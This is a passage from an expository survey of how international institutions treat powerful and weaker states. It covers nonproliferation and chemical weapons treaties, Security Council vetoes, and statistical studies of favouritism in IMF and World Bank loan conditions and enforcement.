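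Pakistan, the natural comparison, also stayed outside the treaty and tested weapons in 1998, but it has no exemption. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia, partly to balance China, and did not sponsor a similar request for Pakistan. But India also had a much better export record, a reason unrelated to alliances. The network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. American sponsorship was clearly necessary for India's exemption, but comparing the two countries does not show how much of the difference was due to it.

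India's market also mattered, because French, Russian and American companies all hoped to sell it reactors. India was therefore partly a state protected by American influence and partly a rising power with something to offer the suppliers.

Nuclear-powered submarines may soon provide another comparison. A comprehensive safeguards agreement allows a non-nuclear-weapon state to use nuclear material for naval propulsion if it makes special arrangements with the IAEA. Australia, which is working with the United States and the United Kingdom, and Brazil, which is developing its own submarine, have told the IAEA that they plan to do this. In 2024 the IAEA was still consulting both governments. If Australia received looser arrangements than Brazil, its alliance might be the reason, but researchers would have to allow for technical differences, since Australia plans to receive sealed reactors while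 Brazil enriches its own uranium.

### Equal duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no privileged class of members. Every state that joins must declare and destroy any chemical weapons it has and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Any member can also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment or restrict access to particular rooms, but it may not refuse the inspection. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it.

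The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, which would let a state join while rejecting a particular duty. The United States achieved a similar effect through its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president deny an inspection that he judges a possible threat to national security. The United States also forbids inspectors to send samples collected on its territory to laboratories abroad, a condition the Senate set when it approved the treaty in 1997.

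The restriction on samples affects how far other states can trust a result. When inspectors send samples off-site, the convention provides for analysis by at least two approved laboratories. Independent laboratories make it harder for the inspected state to influence the findings, or for anyone to dismiss them as one laboratory's error. If samples cannot leave the United States, other members have to rely on analysis done there.

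Under international law, a government cannot use its domestic legislation to excuse a breach of a treaty, so the United States would violate the convention if the president used this power to block a challenge inspection. No member had requested a challenge inspection anywhere by 2025, so the power has remained untested. It may still have discouraged requests, since a government that expects a refusal has less reason to ask. Critics in the United States warned that other countries would copy the restrictions and weaken inspections that the US government wanted.

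### The missed deadline of 2012

The convention gave members until April 2007 to destroy their declared chemical weapons. It allowed an extension of up to five years, to 29 April 2012 at the latest. The two states with the largest stockpiles missed that date, as did Libya.

| State | Share of most dangerous weapons destroyed by the 2012 deadline | When it finished destroying them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 90% | July 2023 |
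| Russia | About 62% | September 2017 |
| Libya | About 54% | January 2014 |

In December 2011, expecting some states to miss the deadline, the members voted 101 to 1 for a procedure to follow if that happened. Each late state had to finish in the shortest time possible, submit a detailed plan with a completion date, report regularly on its progress, and accept visits and annual reviews. The members imposed no penalty. Iran, whose troops and civilians Iraq had attacked with chemical weapons in the 1980s, cast the only vote against. It wanted a firmer response to the breach.

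The convention did allow a harsher response. Its members can restrict or suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a breach. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons.

The United States and Russia were treated more leniently than Syria, but they had also behaved differently. They had declared their stockpiles and were destroying them under continuous inspection, though late, while Syria had used chemical weapons after promising to give them up. Libya is a fairer comparison because it missed the same deadline as the United States and Russia, and it got the same procedure. Albania, one of the poorest countries in Europe, missed its own deadline in 2007 by about ten weeks and also escaped punishment. These cases suggest that members tolerated delay when they believed a state was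 making real progress.

The delay also had practical causes. Destroying old munitions is dangerous and expensive. In the United States, communities near the depots in Colorado and Kentucky opposed incineration, and the army had to develop other methods. Suspending voting rights would not have opened the new plants any sooner.

Still, Libya's case does not rule out the influence of power. The members designed the 2011 procedure mainly for the United States and Russia, and they could hardly have given worse terms in the same decision to a small country with the same deadline. The evidence fits a sensible response to honest delay, but no weak state has kept thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons for eleven years after the final date, so nobody knows whether one would have faced more pressure after five or ten years.

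### Vetoes that protect the holder and its allies

Causes are easier to identify in veto records than in the loan data. When a draft resolution gets at least nine votes but a permanent member votes against it, the veto is clearly why it failed. Three cases fit this pattern.

| Dates of vetoes | State that cast them | What the draft resolutions would have done | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
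| 31 July and 28 October 1986 | United States | Called for compliance with a ruling against the United States | 11 and 11 |
| 24 October, 16 and 17 November 2017 | Russia | Extended an inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria | 11, 11 and 12 |
| 28 March 2024 | Russia | Extended the expert panel on North Korea sanctions | 13 |

In the 1986 case, the United States, a permanent member, was protecting itself. On 27 June, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and by mining Nicaraguan waters. The court ordered it to stop and to pay compensation. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction, and it did not comply.

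Article 94 of the UN Charter lets a state ask the Security Council to enforce such a ruling. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the resulting draft resolution in October, as it had a similar one in July. On 3 November the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, called for full compliance by 94 votes to 3, but the Assembly could not enforce the ruling. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a government friendlier to Washington had taken office.

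The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Council votes, but this duty gave Nicaragua little help because it does not cover decisions under Article 94. Even when the duty might apply, draft resolutions often do not state their legal basis, so a permanent member can argue that it is free to vote. Council members have hardly ever observed the rule since 1960, when Argentina took no part in the vote on its complaint about Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft that deplored its own invasion of Ukraine, and Norway objected that a party to the dispute should have abstained.

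The duty also does not stop a permanent member from protecting an ally. Russia had a military presence in Syria and supported its government, but it was not formally a party to the chemical attacks that the Council's inquiry was investigating. The Council had unanimously created the inquiry in 2015 to identify those responsible. In October 2017 the inquiry's report blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia had first vetoed an extension of the inquiry two days before the report came out. It argued that the investigators had used poor methods and had failed to visit the site, and it proposed its own terms for an extension, which won only four votes. The inquiry closed in November.

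Other states partly replaced the investigation that Russia had blocked in the Security Council. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW, where no state has a veto, identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Its new investigators later found the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks. Russia's veto did not prevent these findings, but it delayed them and kept them out of the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

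In 2024 a Russian veto shielded both North Korea, an ally, and Russia itself from some monitoring. Since 2009 a panel of experts had reported to the Security Council on breaches of its sanctions on North Korea. By 2024 the panel was looking into evidence that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for use in Ukraine, which would have broken sanctions that Russia had voted for. The veto ended the panel's work, although the sanctions remained in force. Russia said the panel had lost its objectivity and the Council should put a time limit on the sanctions. Whether Russia mainly wanted to protect North Korea or itself cannot be determined from the record.

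Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace draws on the team's findings about North Korean reactors and enrichment sites. But the team lacks the authority of a UN panel, and because its members are Western governments and their partners, Russia and China can more easily dismiss its conclusions as partisan.

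Votes like these can overstate or understate how much the veto protects powerful states. A government may readily support a draft that it knows will fail, so eleven votes in favour do not prove that eleven governments would have enforced the Nicaragua ruling. But the record of vetoes also omits proposals that sponsors dropped because they expected a veto. These missing cases probably matter more, since a government that is certain of protection may never face a draft resolution.

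### Treaties that soften duties for weaker states

Some treaties give easier terms to weaker states. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person each year. Later revisions required industrial countries to stop consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996 except for a few essential uses, and gave developing countries until 2010. In 1990 the members also agreed to create a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to help developing countries switch to other chemicals.

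The grace period and the fund gave poor states time and money, which Chayes and Chayes think they often lack. Industrial countries had also produced most of the CFCs already in the atmosphere, so it was arguably fair to give other countries a later deadline.

Bargaining power contributed too. China and India had large populations and growing demand for refrigerators, and by using more CFCs they could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere. Both stayed out until the members had agreed on the fund, with China joining in 1991 and India in 1992. In Stone's terms, they had an outside option that would have harmed the other members. But much smaller countries without this leverage received the same grace period, because eligibility depended on a published threshold rather than a separate bargain with each state.

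The grace period also had an end date, and after 2010 developing countries faced the same ban on CFCs as everyone else. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, nuclear-weapon states keep their status for as long as the treaty lasts, and it has had no expiry date since 1995.

Weaker states also get lighter nuclear monitoring when they have little to inspect. At the end of 2024, 99 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had "small quantities protocols", which suspend many routine procedures for countries with little or no nuclear material. The original version of these protocols suspended so much that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about 14 states in 2024, and it has asked governments to adopt a stricter text.

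### Whether powerful states would have accepted equal duties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members unequal duties, but its text does not show whether the alternative was a treaty with equal duties or no treaty at all. If the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom were unwilling to give up their weapons under any terms, the non-nuclear-weapon states may have got the best deal available. Any of those three governments could have prevented the treaty, because it could not enter into force until all three had ratified it.

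The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, bans nuclear weapons for all its members equally. No nuclear-armed state has joined. This suggests that the strongest states would also have rejected equal duties in 1968, though they had different rivals then and much less experience with nuclear weapons.

The great powers defended the veto in similar terms. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the UN Charter, Australia proposed removing the veto from decisions on peaceful settlement. The proposal failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, a member of the US delegation, told the smaller states that they could defeat the veto if they wished, but that they would then have torn up the Charter, and he ripped up a copy. He may have been right that the Senate would not have approved a Charter without the veto.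 But a threat to walk out works only if others believe it, so he had reason to sound certain, and his warning is weak evidence of what the United States would have accepted.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that powerful states sometimes formally accept equal duties. But the United States had less to lose from that treaty than from giving up nuclear weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their stocks deeply. Downs and colleagues would call the duty to destroy these weapons a shallow commitment for the United States, since much of the destruction would have happened anyway. The convention required a larger change by opening American sites to foreign inspectors, and Congress insisted on limits to those inspections.

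## Statistical studies of loan conditions

The IMF negotiates each loan separately, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets the same duties for every state in a class. If political importance affects IMF loans, countries in similar economic trouble should receive different terms. Researchers had little systematic data on loan terms until the IMF began posting most of its loan agreements online in 1999 and later gave scholars access to its internal database of conditions.

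### How a loan acquires its conditions

A government running short of foreign currency applies to the IMF, which sends staff to negotiate. A confidential brief sets how much they may concede. The government sets out its promised policies in a letter of intent, and the managing director, who heads the staff, presents the programme to the Executive Board. The Board can approve or reject the programme but cannot amend it. The IMF then pays the loan in instalments and usually reviews the government's progress every quarter.

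A programme can contain three types of condition. The last column gives the number of each in the 1992 to 2008 data that Dreher and colleagues obtained from the IMF. A target counts once for each time the IMF tests it.

| Type | What it requires | If the government fails | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior action | A step the government must take before it receives any money | The loan does not start | 2,559 |
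| Performance criterion | Usually a numerical target, such as a limit on the budget deficit | Payments stop unless the Board grants a waiver | 14,962 |
| Structural benchmark | A reform that is hard to express as a number, such as a new banking law | The IMF judges how much the failure matters | 5,429 |

Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, used interviews with IMF officials to show where a powerful government can intervene in IMF loan negotiations. Apart from the borrower's representative, Board members take no part in the negotiations and never see the IMF team's brief or progress reports. This keeps them from telling the borrower the minimum terms the team would accept. However, the US representative routinely interviewed the heads of teams bound for Latin America before and after their trips, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the talks with Mexico,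 Russia, Indonesia and South Korea.

### A Council seat as a measure of importance

An elected seat on the UN Security Council makes a government's vote valuable for two years without necessarily changing the country's economy. Donors appear to value these votes. *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2006) cites estimates by Kuziemko and Werker that US aid to a country rises by an average of 54% when it joins the Council, and UN development aid by 7%.

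The regional groups agree on candidates before about four in five elections, and where states take turns, as in Africa, the timing of a seat is close to random. An earlier study by Dreher and colleagues found that the benefits members get from the IMF drop when their terms end. Lasting qualities of a country, such as good administration, could not explain that drop.

Governments choose whether to stand for a seat on the UN Security Council. A new government that wants closer relations with the West might campaign for one, vote with the United States and cooperate readily with the IMF, all for the same reason. Comparing the country with its earlier self does not solve this problem, because its foreign policy has changed too. And if some governments can wait for a seat before they ask for a loan, Council members will tend to apply in better economic shape than other borrowers, and may need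 fewer conditions.

### Fewer conditions for Council members

In a 2015 journal article, Dreher and colleagues used this design to study 314 programmes in 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. They counted a country as a member from the year of its election. By that definition, only 18 programmes, in 16 countries, went to Council members. These averaged 6.6 conditions a quarter, against 8.3 for the other 296. If membership made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

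They then estimated an equation of this form:

*C* = *α* + *βM* + *γZ* + *u*

*C* is the number of conditions per quarter in a programme. *M* is 1 if the programme began while the country was a member of the Council and 0 otherwise. *Z* stands for other influences, including foreign debt, currency reserves, recent elections, US aid, the size of the IMF loan and the length of the programme, and *u* is the unexplained variation. The baseline *α* differs for each country, so the equation compares each country's programmes with one another. A negative *β* means a Council seat is associated with fewer conditions.

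The estimates of *β* range from −1.3 to −3.3, depending on the statistical method and which other influences are included. Dreher and colleagues summarise them as about two and a half fewer conditions, or 30% of the average of about eight. Smaller loans and extra American aid do not explain the difference, which remains when the equation allows for both.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Dreher and colleagues prefer a method that gives less weight to countries whose numbers fluctuate a lot. With a short list of controls, it gives an estimate of 2.9 fewer conditions and a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 3.1, which is very narrow for a result based on 18 programmes. Ordinary regression on the same data gives almost the same estimate, 3.0, but an interval of about 0.2 to 5.8. Dreher and colleagues say the narrow interval comes from the model with all the controls,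 but their figures for that model imply an interval of about 1.1 to 3.1.

The timing of the programmes raises another doubt. Seven of the 18 began in the year the country was elected. The election takes place in the autumn, so some of these programmes, like Kenya's, started before the government had won its seat. These seven averaged 4.5 conditions a quarter, while the 11 that began during a term averaged 7.9, only slightly below the figure for non-members.

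The comparison may exaggerate the problem. Five of the seven borrowers were poor African countries, and the IMF's programmes for the poorest countries average 6.6 conditions a quarter, compared with 10.1 for its other programmes. Lenders may also have foreseen the election or eased the terms later. Even so, the figures provide little evidence that governments on the Council get easy terms when they sign.

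Several of the more detailed results were weaker than the headline finding:

| What the study measured | Result for Council members |
|---|---|
| Prior actions | Fewer in every version |
| Performance criteria | Fewer, but not reliably so in the smaller samples |
| Structural benchmarks | Fewer only when the equation allows for recent elections |
| Programmes for the poorest countries | Fewer conditions in every version |
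| Other programmes | Fewer conditions, but not reliably so in the smaller samples |
| Range of policy areas | No robust difference |

Many countries lack figures for debt, aid or reserves, so adding all the control variables reduces the sample from 314 programmes to 217. Among the higher-interest programmes, which are not reserved for the poorest countries, it falls from 163 to 94. The estimate for these programmes stays at about two fewer conditions, but it becomes so uncertain, partly because of the missing data, that the true effect could be zero. There are too few data to show whether middle-income members are favoured in the same way as poor ones.

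Council members had fewer conditions on foreign debt, the balance of payments, credit to the government and price controls, but more on the public sector. Dreher and colleagues suggest that governments with some bargaining power might accept conditions in areas where failure is easy to hide in exchange for fewer in areas where it is obvious. This is a guess, but it fits a study they cite, in which Nooruddin and Vreeland found that public wages rose as a share of government spending when democracies on the Council took part in IMF programmes, although such programmes usually call for austerity.

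All of these results concern protected states, since the method leaves out Russia, the only permanent member that borrowed.

### What a count of conditions leaves out

Counting a loan's conditions doesn't measure how severe they are. One condition in the IMF's database required a government to introduce version 1.16f of a customs software package. Another condition might require a government to halve its budget deficit, which could mean cutting pensions or sacking civil servants. A borrower with one condition like that may have a harder programme than a borrower with five technical ones.

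The method of counting also distorts the results. Dreher and colleagues add up every condition that the IMF tested and divide by the number of quarters in the programme. In a three-year programme with 12 prior actions and a single deficit limit tested every quarter, the limit adds one condition per quarter (12 tests over 12 quarters), and the 12 prior actions together also add one. A government that had to pass a dozen unpopular laws before receiving any money could therefore appear to have received lenient terms.

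These errors could hide favouritism as well as exaggerate it. The IMF could give a favoured government the usual number of targets but set each at an easy level, and counting the targets would not reveal this. A long list of conditions also does not guarantee that a programme is demanding or successful. Ukraine's 1998 programme had 227 prior actions and performance criteria, and the country's finances collapsed soon after the programme began.

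One alternative is to count the policy areas that the conditions cover, on the theory that a programme is more intrusive if it covers trade, banking and privatisation as well as the budget. By this measure, Council members had little advantage. Their programmes covered 9.3 areas on average and those of non-members 10.2, a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, the members' performance criteria, which matter most for continued payment, covered about 20% fewer areas.

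### When American support makes a difference

Stone also measured the range of policy areas that loan conditions covered, but he found clear signs of favouritism. He examined programmes in 96 countries between 1992 and 2002, using US foreign aid to measure each country's importance to Washington. For each date the IMF tested compliance, he counted how many of 19 categories of condition applied. The average was about six. He left out prior actions because he wanted to study what governments promised to do in future.

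His theory predicts favours only in urgent cases, so he tested whether the effect of aid depended on three signs of vulnerability: heavy debt payments, a large share of debt due within a year, and dependence on trade. Aid was associated with fewer categories of condition only in countries at least as vulnerable as the average borrower (for example, those whose debt payments took at least 18% of export earnings). In highly vulnerable countries with capable administrations, a large increase in aid (one standard deviation) reduced the range of conditions by a third.

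The effect reversed in countries that received a lot of aid but were not vulnerable. Among these, countries with weak administrations faced about 20% more categories of conditions as aid rose by the same amount. Stone suggests that the staff imposed strict terms while the United States was not paying attention, to have grounds for stopping payments later. Few programmes fell into this group, so the result may not be reliable.

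US aid is a weaker measure than a Council seat because the US chooses which countries to help. Countries that receive a lot of aid may differ from others in ways that also call for fewer conditions. Stone replies that such a difference would have to matter only when a country was financially vulnerable, which is hard to imagine. Vulnerability also made no difference to conditions in countries that received no US aid. If the IMF had been setting fewer conditions for all countries in crisis, those countries should have benefited too.

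The pattern fits direct intervention better than anticipation by staff. It may also explain why Dreher and colleagues found no consistent link between US aid and the number of conditions, since their equation did not allow the effect of aid to vary with vulnerability.

Stone also tested whether a borrower's own weight in the IMF helped it. Neither its quota, which determines most of its votes, nor its population had any effect on the range of its conditions. Among borrowers, then, the range depended on the interest of a powerful patron rather than on formal voting power. This result cannot be extended to the largest shareholders, because the treatment of a country with 1% or 2% of the votes is a poor guide to how the IMF would treat one with 16%.

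Some of the leniency was unrelated to great powers. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa had 21% fewer categories of condition than otherwise similar borrowers. More democratic countries also had fewer, and each additional party in a governing coalition reduced the number by about 2%. Perhaps the staff expected weak or divided governments to fail at anything more ambitious, or perhaps those governments cited their weakness in bargaining. Chayes and Chayes's emphasis on lack of capacity fits the first explanation.

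### American influence or shared influence

Studies link softer IMF loan terms to borrowers' ties with several large shareholders, including the United States. Dreher and Jensen (2007), in *Independent Actor or Agent?*, examined 206 letters of intent from 38 countries and found that countries that voted more often with the United States in the UN General Assembly received fewer conditions, especially before elections. They found the same for countries that voted with the other leading industrial powers. Breen (2014) looked at economic interests instead and found that borrowers received lighter conditions when the IMF's main shareholders had more credit exposure to them. A government might want to protect its own banks from a default, whatever it thinks of the borrower's foreign policy.

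In the conference paper *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, Copelovitch and Powers (2021) argue that scholars have too readily accepted American dominance as a fact. Many studies measure closeness to the United States by votes in the UN General Assembly. These votes are not binding, their topics change from year to year, and some governments vote with Washington because they fear losing aid. Countries such as Egypt and Pakistan have also been important to the United States without agreeing with it.

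They therefore tried other measures of closeness, based on the treaties countries have signed and the international organisations they have joined. Their data cover up to 159 countries between 1974 and 2014. As in the Council study, their equations compare each country with itself over time. The table shows what happened as a country moved further from the United States on each measure.

| Measure of distance | Chance of a new programme | Size of loan | Conditions |
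|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the General Assembly | Slightly lower | No clear difference | More |
| Treaties signed | Higher | Larger | More |
| Organisations joined | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Organisations with enforcement powers joined | No clear difference | No clear difference | More |

The results for treaties contradict the usual view of who gets loans. A country one standard deviation further from the United States was about 6 percentage points more likely to start a programme, and its loan was about 60% larger. On conditions, however, Copelovitch and Powers acknowledge that three of the four measures agree with the older studies. Their findings therefore challenge the usual view more strongly on the distribution of loans than on their conditions.

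They also replaced distance from the United States with average distance from the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom). For treaties and for organisations with enforcement powers, this average predicted conditions about as well as distance from the United States alone. Between 1983 and 2003, the correlations between the five countries' voting affinities with borrowers ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. With relations this similar, statistical tests can rarely separate one country's influence from another's, so softer terms that look like an American favour could equally be a joint decision.

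Disagreements among the five are rarer but more revealing. In 1989 Mexico asked the IMF to increase its loan by 40% so it could pay interest to commercial banks. The case mattered a great deal to the United States, which strongly supported the request, but Britain and Germany opposed it and the IMF postponed the increase.

Yet Copelovitch and Powers do not refute Stone's theory, because they test a different claim. Stone predicts favours for important countries in urgent need, while they test whether closeness to the United States matters on average, across both vulnerable and secure countries. Their preferred measures also rely on countries' treaties, which change slowly, so comparing each country with itself over time may not reveal an effect.

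Their equations also include Council membership, so they partly check the earlier finding. In six of the eight versions that deal with conditions, countries that had been on the Council the year before had significantly fewer conditions, by a measure that weights them instead of simply counting them. In the other two, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The eight versions use overlapping data, so they are not independent confirmations, but the result does hold in a different dataset covering 1980 to 2014, roughly twice the original period.

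### Votes exchanged for loans

A Council seat may also help a country get a loan. In their 2006 paper, Dreher and colleagues studied 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that elected members were about 20% more likely to receive IMF programmes, though their loans were no larger than those of other borrowers. Copelovitch and Powers, however, found that membership had practically no effect on whether a country started a new programme the following year. Their study is not an exact replication, because it differs in period, controls and definition of the outcome, but it makes the link between seats and access to loans less certain than the link between seats and conditions.

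Tanzania in the 1970s illustrates what trading votes for money might look like. It received its first IMF loan, which had no policy conditions, in 1974, the year it ran for a Council seat. In 1975 it voted with the United States, Britain, France and Japan on every resolution that passed, and in August it signed another loan agreement with only light conditions. In 1976 it supported resolutions against South Africa and Indonesia on which the United States abstained. The IMF never paid out the loan agreed in August 1975.

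The sequence is suggestive, but the first loan came from a special fund for countries hit by the rise in oil prices, and that fund attached almost no conditions to any country's loan. Other cases fit less well. Ecuador, for example, abstained on a major resolution about Iraq in April 1991, while on the Council, and still signed an IMF programme that December.

A permanent member can also trade its vote for favours. Dreher and colleagues cite accounts by Eldar that the United States helped China obtain World Bank loans in return for China's abstention on a 1994 resolution about Haiti. If these accounts are accurate, China gained a financial benefit by not using its veto, a power that elected members lack. But the help concerned access to loans and does not show that China's conditions were lighter.

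Dreher, Lang, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2022), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, looked for trades of votes for money by comparing Security Council votes with American aid and IMF loans from 1960 to 2015. Among governments that voted with the United States, friendly ones tended to receive aid directly from Washington, while less friendly ones tended to receive IMF loans. They suggest this is because American voters would object to open payments to an unfriendly government, and IMF money attracts less notice.

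If this is right, studies that test only for favours to allies will miss an important group of protected states. It might also help explain why Copelovitch and Powers found that countries further from the United States, as measured by treaties, received more and larger loans. Some of those countries could have received their loans in return for particular votes while remaining distant in general, though average distance alone can't show whether they did.

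Lighter loan conditions for a government may not benefit its population. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that countries' economic growth suffers while they are on the UN Security Council. They attribute this to money that comes without demands for better policy and can keep a bad government in office. Dreher and colleagues think their own results support this explanation, but they do not assume that the IMF's usual conditions are the right ones.

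### World Bank conditions and the Chinese alternative

Clark and Dolan (2021), in *Pleasing the Principal*, found a similar pattern in the policy changes that the World Bank has required from borrowers since 2005. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly had to make fewer changes, in fewer and less sensitive areas of policy. Voting records have the weaknesses that Copelovitch and Powers describe, so this evidence would be stronger if other measures of closeness to the United States gave the same result.

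However, Clark and Dolan found no sign that borrowers traded favours for active American intervention, so they attribute the pattern to staff who have absorbed American preferences. Stone's account of direct intervention at the IMF could also be correct. The World Bank mostly funds long-term development, so fewer of its loans involve emergencies in which a government would call on Washington. The IMF deals with sudden crises, which give a US president or treasury secretary more reason to step in.

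The spread of Chinese lending lets researchers test whether a borrower with no powerful patron gets easier terms when it can borrow elsewhere. In *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, Hernandez (2017) studied African countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that the World Bank set fewer conditions for those that also received Chinese finance. The Bank may ask less of a government that can borrow from Beijing because it wants to keep lending.

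The finding may have other explanations. China may have chosen to lend to countries with oil, minerals or improving economies, which needed the Bank's reforms less. Chinese lending also grew while the Bank was reducing conditions for borrowers generally, so the result depends on how well the study controls for that trend. But if Hernandez is right, even a poor country with few votes can get softer terms when a rival lender is willing to replace the Bank.

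## What happens when borrowers break their commitments

Governments often break their loan conditions, and counts of those conditions do not show how the IMF responds. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) cites a survey by IMF researchers, which found that non-compliance had interrupted 70% of 1990s programmes at some point.

### From a missed target to the next payment

The IMF usually enforces a loan in these steps:

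1. If a review finds that the government has missed a performance criterion, the next instalment stops automatically. In most cases neither the Executive Board nor senior managers discuss it.
2. The government can ask the Board for a waiver. The Board may grant one if the breach was minor or temporary, or if the government has already corrected it, and payments then continue.
3. Without a waiver, the government negotiates with the staff over what it must do to get back on track. The staff may insist on the original targets or accept easier ones.
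4. The Board decides whether to resume payments.

The first step leaves little room for favouritism, since a target for currency reserves is either met or missed. Waivers and resumptions depend on judgement, and a government with powerful allies can ask them for help with those decisions.

Lenient enforcement can matter more than a short list of conditions. Suppose a government would gain 5 from pre-election spending that breaches its programme, and would lose 1 for every month without IMF money. It would keep its promise if it expected a six-month suspension, because it would lose 6, but it would go ahead with the spending if it expected to lose only 2 from a two-month suspension. Adding more conditions would not help, because the government would break those too whenever the gain exceeded 2.

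In this example, the IMF suspends only the loan of the government that expects leniency. Favoured borrowers should therefore have more suspensions than others, but shorter ones. A researcher who counted suspensions without measuring their length might conclude that the IMF treats its favourites harshly.

Stone's *Lending Credibility* (2002) builds this reasoning into a formal model. Refusing to pay an important country harms the IMF more than refusing to pay an ordinary one, while the benefit to its reputation is the same. The IMF therefore requires ordinary borrowers to meet their original targets before it resumes payments, but resumes payments to important ones after some improvement in policy. Other governments know about this distinction, so leniency towards Russia need not persuade Bulgaria that it can expect the same. In the model, the IMF would prefer to treat everyone strictly, but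 it cannot commit to doing so while its Board reflects the immediate interests of the leading governments.

Roland Vaubel had earlier blamed the IMF's staff, who in his view like to lend because new loans justify their budget, while the large shareholders want strict enforcement. If he is right, the IMF should be strictest with important countries, because the shareholders watch those cases most closely. Stone's model predicts that the IMF will be least strict with those countries.

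### How long suspensions last

*Lending Credibility* tests the model on monthly data from 26 post-communist countries in the 1990s. Stone measures the "punishment interval", which is how long a government cannot draw IMF money after its programme goes off track. These intervals were shorter in large countries and in those that received a lot of American aid. The countries with generous American aid also had more erratic economic policies and more frequent suspensions, as the model predicts. Aid from other governments had no such effect.

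Stone derived the main features of the model from Russia's dealings with the IMF between 1992 and 1996. He therefore treats his Russian interviews up to 1997 as an illustration and tests the model on later events and other countries.

Africa provided a harder test, because few African governments have much influence in Washington. Stone's study covers the years 1990 to 2000 and 53 African countries, 35 of which had IMF programmes. It measures their ties to the United States and to the two main former colonial powers, France and Britain. The measures include membership of the CFA franc zone, a group of mostly former French colonies whose currencies France guarantees, and membership of the Commonwealth, which consists mainly of former British colonies.

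| Tie or characteristic | Best estimate of its effect on a suspension | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most American aid rather than least | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 | At least 4.7 months shorter |
| Voting most like France in the UN rather than least | Much shorter | More than 7 months shorter |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone | Almost 17 months shorter | At least 6 months shorter |
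| Membership of the Commonwealth | About a year shorter | Between 2 weeks and 2 years shorter |
| Voting like the United States in the UN | No clear effect | |
| French or British aid | No clear effect | |
| Size of the borrower's IMF quota | No clear effect | |

The result for American aid depends heavily on Egypt, which received about $2 billion a year in the early 1990s, when the African average was $32 million. At the rate Stone estimates, an extra $100 million would shorten a suspension by only about 5%. For most African governments, therefore, ties to France or Britain mattered far more than American aid.

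The length of a suspension had little to do with economic performance. A sharp fall in reserves made a suspension more likely but did not predict how long it would last. Short-term government debt was the only economic measure that did. This fits the idea that the IMF follows rules when it suspends payments but negotiates before resuming them.

Members of the CFA zone had shorter suspensions but did not go longer without a breach, which suggests that better economic management does not explain the shorter suspensions. French and British ties did not clearly make breaches more frequent, although under the model they should have. Only American aid had both predicted effects, shorter suspensions and more frequent breaches. Countries without American aid kept their programmes in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was at its height.

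Stone inferred most suspensions from payment records and published sources, so his measure of punishment may include some governments that had chosen not to draw the money. That would distort the results if countries with strong patrons made this choice more or less often than others. However, in his later work, *Controlling Institutions*, Stone used new data, archives and interviews and again found that American interests influenced enforcement.

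### World Bank payments to friends and others

The economist Ravi Kanbur argued in 2000 that only American and French pressure could explain why the World Bank kept paying Zaire and Senegal in the 1980s and early 1990s after they had repeatedly broken their loan conditions. Christopher Kilby's *The political economy of conditionality*, published in 2009, tests whether this was a general pattern. It covers the years 1984 to 2005 and 97 countries with structural adjustment loans, which the Bank gave in return for economic reforms.

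Kilby could not see the conditions of each loan or the payments made under it. He used inflation and changes in the official exchange rate as signs of compliance, since these loans often required governments to control inflation or devalue their currencies. He counted a country as a friend of the United States if, in the previous year, it had voted with Washington more often on UN votes the State Department considered important than on UN votes in general. In simplified form, his equation is:

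ln(*payments*) = ln(*commitments*) + *βX* + *γ*(*X* × *F*) + other influences

*X* is inflation, and *F* is 1 for a friend and 0 for any other country. If the Bank cuts payments when inflation rises, *β* is negative. If it treats friends the same way, *γ* is zero. If it ignores inflation in friendly countries, *γ* cancels out *β*.

Kilby found that friendship did cancel out the penalty. When inflation rose by 20 percentage points in a country that was not a friend, the Bank paid about $16 million less, compared with a typical annual payment of $119 million. In friendly countries, inflation made no measurable difference to payments. Similarly, when governments failed to devalue their currencies, the Bank paid less only to those that were not friends.

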